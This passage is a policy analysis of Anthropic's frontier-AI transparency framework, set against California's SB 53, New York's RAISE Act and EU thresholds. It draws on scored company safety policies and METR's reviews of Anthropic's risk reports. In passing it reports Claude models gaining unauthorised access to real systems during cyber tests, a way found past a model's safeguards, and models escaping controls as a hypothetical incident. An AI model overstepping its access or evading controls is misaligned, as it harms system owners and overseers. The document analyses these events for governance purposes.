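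Their main example was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the same month that Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1 reason before answering, whereas many people had expected the next advance to come from a much larger training run. The model did better on many tasks when it had more time to think. A far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's training compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

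Compute is also becoming harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers had to restart. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, but it does not mention artificial data or failed runs. If states answer these questions differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one state and not in another, and companies could try to keep their models just under the threshold.

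Some dangers also lie outside any single model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithm that a foreign government wants to steal, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI developers to banks, which American law regulates partly by size, because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug usually doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

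Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on broadly defined advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Anthropic's R&D example uses the same amount. Counting planned spending is useful because a test based only on last year's accounts can miss a fast-growing lab in the year it first releases a powerful model. SB 53's revenue test has this problem.

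A company might try to avoid coverage by spreading its spending over several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that the law already has ways to treat related companies as one, and that the tactic would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. SB 53 addresses the problem by counting affiliates' revenue.

This is a strong case against relying on compute alone, but it supports a spending test better than a revenue test, because research spending reflects how much frontier development a company is doing, while revenue mostly reflects how much it sells. However, what counts as spending on "AI R&D" is open to argument. For example, a data centre may train models at night and serve customers during the day, and accountants would have to divide the cost. Revenue is a simpler test, and simplicity is one of the factors SB 53 requires officials to consider when they review its definitions.

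Anthropic's 2026 version is a compromise that keeps a compute test but adds spending as an alternative to revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such combinations were worth considering as an intermediate step, though these would keep some of the problems of counting compute. The compute test matters very little for a company the size of OpenAI or Google, because both are far above 10^25 however one counts. It is most likely to cause disputes about a company that has spent over $1 billion but says all its models are small.

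### Cheaper training and foreign developers

A rule for large companies doesn't cover a small company that builds a dangerous model, and building one may become easier for small companies as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train today and the compute required halves every year. After one year, a model with that capability would no longer exceed California's threshold. It would stay above Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for a little over three more years.

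However, the lower compute threshold would help cover only large companies. Anthropic's proposal applies the compute test in addition to the size tests, so a firm with little revenue and modest spending would be exempt however much compute it used. Only the EU's rule, which has no size test, would cover such a firm.

Supporters of these rules, including Anthropic, have largely conceded the point. California's legislature stated in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or companies behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan admitted they had no very good answer for what to do if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They feared that strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and doubted that such controls would work without international cooperation. They preferred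 heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

They still thought special rules for the largest developers would be necessary, since some dangers would appear in frontier models first. This seems right for a disclosure rule in particular. If a large company reports that its new model can help a novice make a pathogen, governments learn what cheaper models may later be able to do and have some time to prepare.

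The state laws are harder to enforce against foreign developers. Crowell & Moring conclude that they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. A foreign company that wants American customers has a reason to comply. But one with no staff or assets in the United States could ignore a fine, and if it published its model's weights, no later penalty could recall the copies. Mittelsteadt was therefore right about determined bad actors when he told Reason that no American law would matter if "bad actors abroad" built a catastrophic system. He also said that such a law could get in the way of people using AI for defence.

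In response, Anthropic proposed periodic review, and by 2026 it wanted one at least every year. A review's effect depends on who can act on it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The final version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. New York's office must start reporting a year later. The European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds itself, and *Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

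Reviewers may need to raise or lower a threshold. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those will no longer be at the frontier, which is a reason to raise the threshold, though there would be reason to lower it if dangerous models need less compute. A critique of the July 2026 bill, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the responsible official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This would protect small companies from unexpected new duties but leave the official unable to respond if training dangerous models takes less compute.

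The other reply is to measure what models can do. Anthropic suggested that a capability threshold might make sense later, and the Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal body develop a definition based on the capabilities relevant to each risk. The EU's Commission can already place a model in the systemic-risk category because of its capabilities or impact, even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations.

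Measuring capability directly makes sense in principle, because capability is what makes a model dangerous. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, companies have a reason not to look for one. Dangerous abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Tests also become outdated quickly, as happened with the coding benchmarks Anthropic relied on in 2024. The EU avoids some of these difficulties by using compute as the default measure and capability to correct it, though its officials must be able to judge models well.

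If Congress replaced the compute threshold with a capability threshold but kept the requirement for high revenue or spending, a small firm with a dangerous model would still be exempt. Anthropic did not say which of these two tests a capability threshold would replace.

### Would the rules protect Anthropic from competition?

Reason magazine argued in June 2025 that Amodei's proposal would reduce competition for Anthropic at the expense of innovation, security and consumers. It saw the proposal as a typical case of an established company asking for regulation that keeps newcomers out and protects its profits.

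Reason's argument describes a real pattern, since large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily. But Reason was responding to Amodei's essay, a month before Anthropic published any thresholds, and the exemptions remove most of the problem. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and $50 million in research spending would have no duties under either version of Anthropic's proposal. A company that only builds products on other companies' models would also be exempt, whatever its size.

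The Next Web calculated that the 2026 thresholds would capture Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. A newcomer would have a small advantage over these companies because it would be exempt from the rules. By the time it spent $1 billion a year on research, the cost of publishing a few documents would be trivial. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic included the exemption for smaller companies among the merits of SB 53.

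Trade groups' positions on SB 53 also fit badly with Reason's account. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Chamber of Progress as an opponent of the bill, and TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association as opposed unless it was amended. All three have large technology companies among their members or backers. If disclosure rules were a good way to keep out competitors, these groups would probably have been keener on the bill. However, the committee noted that some might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

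Reason's argument is more convincing for mid-sized companies. Under the looser reading of the July 2025 examples, the small lab with $150 million in revenue would have had the same duties as Google. It might have delayed growing past the threshold, or sold itself to a larger company with a compliance department. The higher revenue threshold in the 2026 version reduces this problem, and California's lighter duties for smaller frontier developers make the increase in duties less abrupt.

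Anthropic could also gain an advantage over its large rivals. It already published a safety policy and detailed system cards, so a law requiring them would add little work, while a competitor that had published less would have to hire people and change its release process. But that competitor would have hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue or a research budget of over $1 billion, and it could remove most of the disadvantage by doing the same work.

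## Do published safety policies tell outsiders what they need to know?

Anthropic argued that if companies had to publish safety policies and system cards, outsiders could tell responsible developers from irresponsible ones. Several leading companies already publish both, so researchers can check how much readers learn from them. Two research teams have scored what companies publish. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has compared Anthropic's public statements about risk with some of the private evidence behind them.

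### What the policies promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. They scored Anthropic on version 2.2 of its RSP, which was in force when the company made its July 2025 proposal.

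The study has 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, reducing the risks, and governance. On each criterion, a policy gets 0% if it ignores the subject, 25% for a sketchy treatment and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider", because outsiders can check whether a company has kept a firm promise.

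One criterion is whether a company states its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. A complete statement would combine severity with probability, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. No company gave one. OpenAI came closest to specifying the severity, by counting harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But it did not say how likely such a disaster would have to be before it held a model back. When a company calls its risks "acceptable", readers therefore can't tell whether they would agree.

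Eight of the 12 policies scored 0% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other four scored 10%. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The low totals call for some caution because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score only 51%, and Anthropic's score was already two-thirds of that. SaferAI had also helped write the policy of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

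A more serious limitation is that the scores measure what companies write down. A company may be more careful than its policy requires, or may ignore the policy. A company that sets a danger threshold far too high still gets credit for having one. Meta scored 21% in this study and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers what companies do, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

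The ranking is therefore not very informative, but the evidence of vagueness is useful because anyone can check it against the policies. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the policies are currently better suited to companies' own learning than to helping outsiders hold them to account. Anthropic's July framework would have changed this only a little, because it would have required companies to describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but not to make firm or measurable promises.

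Anthropic's proposal would have required covered developers to address radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks, which Cohere's policy leaves out on the ground that research on them is immature. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a policy but had not done so. A legal duty would help most with companies like these, if they were large enough for the law to cover.

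### What companies disclose about their models

The second set of scores, from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers much more than safety. It rates 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 pieces of information about how they built their main model, what it can do and how people use it. Two researchers scored every item independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then challenge the results. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's, from public documents and used an AI agent to search for information they had missed.

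The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Most of the fall comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored, so it supports Anthropic's warning that companies might stop disclosing things voluntarily less than it seems to. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse. AI21 Labs' score fell slightly, and the average for the other eight fell six points, from about 53 to about 47, compared with 17 points for the overall average.

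The test also became harder. Of the 100 items, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had tightened some of the others. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point by vaguely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. These changes probably caused part of the remaining six-point fall, though nobody can say how much.

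Some companies did withdraw information. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and how much compute it had used. These cases support Anthropic's warning better than the average does. But Anthropic's framework would not have restored any of this information, because it does not cover training data or computing.

| Company | Safety policy, Stelling and colleagues | Transparency Index, 2024 | Transparency Index, 2025 |
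|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 51 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 21% | 60 | 31 |
| Google | 20% | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 18% | 41 | 39 |
| xAI | 16% | Not scored | 14 |

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, with an average score of 15%. They also disclosed little about how much people use their models (25%), training compute (26%) and the models' effects after release (29%). Only IBM and the business software company Writer revealed how much compute they had used for the final training run. Google declined to give the figure because it might reveal trade secrets and help others reverse-engineer its models. If a law identifies frontier models by training compute, outsiders therefore usually have to estimate whether a model is over the threshold.

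The companies averaged 32% on risks. Only four of the 13 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results with the model. A compulsory system card would make the biggest difference here, because Google, Meta and xAI would have to do the same for the risks in their policies. Readers would still have to take the results largely on trust, because the July framework would require only a summary. Only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests, and no company released them for its safeguard tests.

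IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, so companies can disclose far more than most of them do. But IBM sells to businesses that want such assurances, and its model cost only about $10 million to build. Anthropic has more to lose from disclosure, and its entry lists the information for 27 of the 100 items as proprietary.

### What Anthropic's risk reports leave out

Anthropic now publishes more about risk than its July proposal would require. Its second Risk Report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long and includes some embarrassing material. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists sections on training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and on AI agents that had access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring. A security-minded commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from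 misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that it had earlier missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

Readers of Anthropic's earlier publications could not have known about the classifier gap, because the company did not know about it. Anthropic could have certified in good faith that its safeguards were working, and a ban on intentionally false statements would not have applied. Regular reporting may have helped uncover the gap, since a company that has to write a long account of its safeguards has a reason to check them. But readers learned of the problem only after it had lasted for most of a year.

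METR's work clarifies what the public could not learn from the August report. One section of the report dealt with AI that speeds up AI research, which could make models dangerous before developers have suitable safeguards. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

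Anthropic's public statement fairly summarized its best guess, but it made a close judgment look settled. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could not have judged this from the statement, even though the policy that set the threshold was public.

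METR also assessed Anthropic's rate of progress itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, and took no payment. They concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

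Few outsiders could have produced such an estimate, and readers cannot check most of it. METR explained in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other AI developers.

If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing a guide to it would add to the danger, so this reason is hard to dismiss. But redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction. METR helped readers by negotiating the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Under the July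 framework, readers would have only the company's own note about each redaction.

People took METR's conclusions seriously without seeing the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment led many to expect advanced AI sooner. They were trusting METR's judgement, which is reasonable given how much access METR had, but they could not examine the evidence themselves.

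The amount of redaction seems to depend on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Companies may be able to discuss how they control their agents without telling competitors much, whereas the speed of their research is close to the centre of their business.

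Publication is still useful when the evidence is incomplete, because experts can criticise the reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, so an expert could have raised that objection without special access. But METR noted that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests.

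### Whether published promises last

Anthropic hoped that a publication rule would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a good test, because in February 2026 version 3.0 dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally if the required safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic published extensive reasons for the revision, and Stelling and colleagues cite it as an example of how companies can explain such changes. Careful readers also had some warning, because version 2.2 of the policy already contained the argument Anthropic later used to drop the pause, that one careful company should not hold back alone. That version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed similarly dangerous models without equivalent protections, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, Anthropic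 would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Publishing the RSP let everyone see the change and argue about it, but did not give outsiders a way to prevent it. The July framework would not have prevented the change or required Anthropic to explain it. A company that weakens a promise in public may lose some trust, but Anthropic evidently thought the change was worth that risk.

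Other companies have explained less. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two competitors' policies and found no clear justification for several changes:

- **xAI** had committed in February 2025 to outside testing of its safeguards. By August it had removed that commitment and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. It also removed specific danger thresholds from its draft, after releasing a model, Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them.
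- **Google DeepMind** had described one of its thresholds as a substantial acceleration of AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In the next version it dropped both the number and the dates. It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

Either company may have had good reasons for its changes, and may have kept stricter rules internally. But outsiders could find the changes only because they had both versions. Anthropic's framework would let companies keep their old policies in private files, which is a weakness. Google DeepMind's change also makes a future dispute harder to settle, because "substantially accelerating" gives an evaluator no number to test, whereas METR could compare its estimate for Anthropic with a factor of two.

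A published policy at least gives outsiders grounds for complaint when a company seems to break it. In July 2025, Fortune reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report, although the company had committed to sharing its test results. This case is simpler than the disputes over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were about what the companies' commitments meant.

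Anthropic's proposed law would have dealt well with the Grok 4 case, assuming it covered xAI, because the missing system card would have been a violation. It would have been less useful against OpenAI, since the attorney general would have had to prove what an unclear policy required. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own policy, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Precise promises are easier to enforce, so a company worried about fines has a reason to make its next policy vaguer.

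## What did critics say the 2025 framework left out?

Anthropic's July 2025 framework would not have stopped a company from writing a vague or weak policy, and critics found other gaps. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reviewed the framework the week it came out in *AI 124 Grokless Interlude* and called it "the least you can do". He thought Anthropic had looked for the most useful requirements with no real downside. He would have been happy to see them become law, but he did not think they would be "remotely enough".

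Few others examined the two-page framework closely. California's SB 53 drew more detailed criticism after it became law in September 2025. Most of that criticism also applies to Anthropic's framework, because both leave companies to write their own safety policies. SB 53 is also stricter than the framework on several points.

### Outside audits

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, welcomed the framework in July as a sign that the debate had moved on to what AI rules should say, according to Winsome Marketing's blog post *Anthropic's Transparency Framework*. By November, ARI was arguing that SB 53, a similar California law, would not be good enough for the whole country. Its first complaint in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) was that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. ARI said the state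 would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and would probably act only in egregious cases. It quoted the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which cited tobacco companies as proof that an industry can mislead the public even when the evidence is available.

A case from early 2026 shows what an auditor could add. Google updated Deep Think, a version of its Gemini model, and said that its safety tests of an earlier model still applied. It later said further tests had confirmed the update was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* concluded that users had apparently had an unannounced frontier model for seven days. An auditor could have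 asked Google which model Deep Think was using instead of inferring it from the timing, as outsiders had to.

Anthropic did not object to outside testing itself. In March 2025 it had told California's working group that it already used third parties to supplement its own tests. The best reason for leaving audits out of a law was that few organisations could do them. California's legislators sensibly allowed for this when they amended SB 53 in July 2025. The amendment required yearly audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols, but gave the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

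The final law no longer included the audits. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, it wrote that the bill put the working group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure. That description was generous, since the working group had said that independent verification was necessary. In May 2026, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that Anthropic had since backed an Illinois bill that does require audits.

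### A minimum standard for the policies

Most items on the framework's list of "minimum standards" are subjects a policy must cover, such as who is responsible for it. None sets a requirement for how good the company's tests or safeguards must be. ARI made the same complaint about SB 53. A large company could publish a policy saying that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant, and it could drop a promise at any time by publishing a new version.

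Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) also objected that SB 53 doesn't define an adequate risk assessment or require any particular tests. It argued that companies have to describe their practices but never have to prove that they work. It added that other disclosure laws had not solved the problems they dealt with, since financial disclosure didn't prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels haven't ended obesity.

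These comparisons expect too much of disclosure. Nutrition labels may still help some people eat better, and Anthropic never claimed that disclosure alone would prevent catastrophes. It mainly wanted to give lawmakers evidence and let the public compare companies. But Stanford Law School was right that disclosure works partly through customers and investors, who can leave a company they distrust. That pressure is likely to be weak for catastrophic risks. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers, and a business choosing a coding assistant has little reason to pay more for one with better biological safeguards.

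ARI preferred New York's RAISE Act, in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, which required safety protocols to be reasonable. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to turn the best practices in companies' own policies into binding standards. Anthropic's point that test methods soon go out of date is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but ARI did not ask for that. ARI's president, Brad Carson, compared AI companies with carmakers, banks and drug companies, which all have clear federal rules.

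A reasonableness requirement also has a drawback, because companies can't be sure in advance what a court will accept. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained in June 2025 that some of the RAISE Act's key definitions were too broad or unclear for companies to know how to comply. But Anthropic had suggested something close to ARI's approach in October 2024, when it proposed that regulators name the threats a policy must address "under some standard of reasonableness" and leave the details to companies.

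### Power to stop a release

Under the framework, a company could publish alarming test results and still release the model if its own policy allowed it, and no official could block the release. ARI pointed out that SB 53 has the same gap because it doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. ARI wanted federal experts to have legal authority to respond in an emergency. Stanford Law School noted that the vetoed SB 1047 would have banned companies from deploying models that failed safety tests.

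The main argument against such a power is that officials could misuse it or get the science wrong. Anthropic had disliked even the attorney general's power under SB 1047 to sue before any harm had occurred.

But even if a transparency law gives officials no power to block models, they may do so under laws written for other purposes. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #173* that in June 2026 the White House used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were still unavailable a week later. The administration said someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, the method amounted to asking the model to fix insecure code, and older models could easily find the same flaws. Laws not designed for blocking models may not specify what evidence officials need or give the company a quick appeal.

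### Incidents, internal models and stolen weights

Comparing the framework with SB 53 and with Anthropic's other documents shows three other gaps. The critics above did not criticize the framework for these, although ARI listed incident reports and information about internal use among the things SB 53 provides.

The framework doesn't require companies to report safety incidents to anyone. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Without such a rule, a company could discover that someone had stolen its model, or that the model had escaped its controls, and keep this from the government and from other companies facing the same problem.

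The July framework does not mention reports on critical safety incidents. Anthropic had objected to the details of an earlier reporting rule. In June 2025, Clark complained that the RAISE Act defined incidents too broadly and allowed only 72 hours to report them, which he said would lead companies to report too much and distract them from serious problems. Alex Bores, the bill's author, replied that financial firms have the same deadline for cyber incidents and that the first report could be short. Three months later, Anthropic supported SB 53's longer deadline. In 2026, Amodei described incident reports as part of Anthropic's original case for transparency, which is true of the state laws it supported but not of the July framework.

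Even a law that requires incident reports can leave out important events. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been taking cybersecurity tests, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The July 2025 framework would not have required Anthropic to report these incidents. SB 53 probably would not have either, because most of its incident categories involve death or injury.

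The framework would require companies to publish test results only when they deploy a model, not while they use it internally. Anthropic published a detailed account of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities even though it held the model back, but under the framework another company could have used such a model internally for months without publishing anything about it. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, requires companies to give the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

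**Security of model weights.** Despite the name "Secure Development Framework", the text mentions model security only as a reason for redacting information. A company could therefore publish a full account of its safety tests while leaving its weights easy to steal. In October 2024 Anthropic had argued that the security part of a policy like its own served national security and protected companies' innovations. Companies may already have a commercial reason to guard their weights, but they would consider only their own losses from a theft, which could be much smaller than the harm to everyone else. ARI counted cybersecurity protections among the advantages of the original RAISE Act.

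### Everyday harms

A Winsome Marketing blog post is one of the few pieces that criticised the framework's choice of subject. It said the focus on catastrophic risks sidestepped more common harms such as algorithmic bias, privacy violations and job losses. The post is unreliable on the law, since it treats the ban on false statements as criminal when the framework proposes civil penalties, but it is right that the framework covers none of the harms it lists.

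Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made a similar point about Anthropic's own safety policy. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, an article reproduced by the institute, she said that since its first policy, the company had paid too much attention to possible future catastrophes and too little to harm from current technology, including ordinary chatbot errors. The article mentions that people had used Claude to commit fraud, to try to write malware and to steal data from the Mexican government.

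Anthropic argued in 2024 that existing regulation handled catastrophic risks badly. It had also said it was addressing nearer-term problems in other ways, such as its work on election integrity and a child-safety programme with the non-profit Thorn. This division is reasonable as long as other laws address the nearer-term problems, and the July framework would not have overridden those laws. Adding bias and privacy to the framework would also have made it cover many more companies, because a small firm's hiring software can discriminate even if it is far less advanced than frontier models.

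Job losses fit the framework even less well. Before release, a company can test whether its model helps people make a pathogen, but not how many employers will use it to replace staff. Anthropic dealt with the subject separately in June 2026, when Amodei suggested measures such as tax incentives for keeping workers and insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs.

### What Anthropic had asked for in 2024

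In its October 2024 post, Anthropic anticipated the criticisms about verification and weak policies. Its July 2025 framework dropped or softened several of the proposals in that post.

| | October 2024 post | July 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the safety policy | Capability thresholds and the safeguards they trigger | How the company assesses and reduces risks; no mention of thresholds |
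| Checking companies' statements | "Some mechanism" to verify them | Self-certification, with penalties for lying |
| Preventing weak policies | Incentives, such as a reasonableness standard or comparison with the best policies | A list of subjects to cover; "unreasonable" risk left undefined |
| Main risks discussed or listed | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; accidental or autonomous behaviour | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; misaligned autonomy |

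The July framework left out the thresholds. Outsiders can hold a company to an if-then commitment like those in the RSP, but the framework would also accept a policy that promised to test each model and apply whatever safeguards seemed appropriate. Such a promise is very hard to break, so a ban on lying about it would achieve little. Anthropic described the policies it had in mind as "akin to" its own RSP, so it may have expected companies to include thresholds anyway. But other companies' published policies are often vague, which suggests that a law would have to require thresholds to get them.

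The criticism that the framework left out verification is only partly right, since employees could report a company's false statements. But such reports don't help when the company is honestly mistaken, as Anthropic was about a gap in its weapons classifiers.

### The missing cyber risk

Cyberattacks were the first danger Anthropic discussed in October 2024, but nine months later the risks it wanted companies to address did not include them. The blog post says those risks "must include" weapons and misaligned autonomy, which allows for others, while the framework defines catastrophic risks as only those two groups. A model that broke into a hospital's network on its own might count as misaligned autonomy, but one that did so on a criminal's instructions would not.

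Comparing the texts also shows that the framework did not explicitly name cyber risk, an omission that soon looked serious. In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Its compliance document for California's SB 53, published that December, covers offensive cyber operations. When Anthropic announced the document, it repeated its request for a federal law and named only the two original groups of risk, although it now introduced them with the word "including". Anthropic thus published a plan for cyber risk in California without clearly asking Congress to require one from its competitors.

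After Claude Mythos Preview, cyber risk became central to Anthropic's case. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Anthropic's framework of that month lists four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It no longer lists chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz thought the four were good choices but also wanted a catch-all category, because nobody knows what the next danger will be. The 2025 framework supports his argument, since it left out cyber risk, which Anthropic would treat as the most pressing risk less than a year later.

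### The case for asking for less

Amodei's 2026 essay gives the fullest defence of the earlier approach. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon or might act dangerously on its own. It was much less clear what form the risks would take, how to test for them or what would reduce them. A detailed law written then could have created much pointless work while missing the most important dangers. Under the earlier approach, disclosure would come first and supply the evidence for more precise rules.

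Amodei drew on Anthropic's experience with its own RSP. He wrote that when the company set itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, the unimportant ones would very likely end up "consuming 95% of our compliance efforts", while some of the biggest risks would be missing from the list. The 95% figure is illustrative, but he said Anthropic had seen the problem several times. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy, but changing a law is much harder. The missing cyber risk is a good example of a major risk left off a list.

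There was also a political case for leaving out federal audits and licences, since a White House that had just backed the moratorium on state AI laws was unlikely to accept them. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) described transparency as a light-touch approach to policy. Amodei admitted that measures of this kind were "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". If the realistic alternative was no federal law, a weak law that made every leading company publish its policy and test results would have been a clear improvement.

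This defence justifies some of the omissions better than others. It works well for detailed testing rules and fairly well for the power to stop a release, since officials would have needed a good way to judge which models were too dangerous. It also gains some support from California, where even a sympathetic legislature dropped the audits.

That argument is much less convincing for incident reports, which require little work until something goes wrong and are one of the best ways to learn about dangers nobody had listed. California enacted requirements for these reports, and for the summaries on internal use, less than three months after Anthropic published its framework. Congress would have been harder to persuade, but Anthropic could have asked. The 95% problem is also a weak objection to audits, because an auditor who checks whether a company follows its current policy doesn't force it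 to keep an outdated one.

Some critics thought Anthropic's caution was harmful. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, complained that Amodei's 2026 essay was "softpedaling" and that mild, carefully hedged posts help keep the public calm. He was writing about a stronger proposal than the 2025 framework, so his complaint applies at least as well to the framework. But a blunter warning in July 2025 might not have won more votes in Congress.

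ARI's objection about updating the law is harder to answer. It accepted that SB 53 was a good first step for California, whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can easily return to the subject. Congress can take years to update a law even when most people agree that it should. ARI therefore wanted any federal law to let an agency change which companies it covers, what their policies must contain and which incidents they must report. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it also wrote that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology develops. The July framework gives no agency that power, so if Congress had enacted it as written, the rules might have stayed the same for years.

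## How much of the proposal became law?

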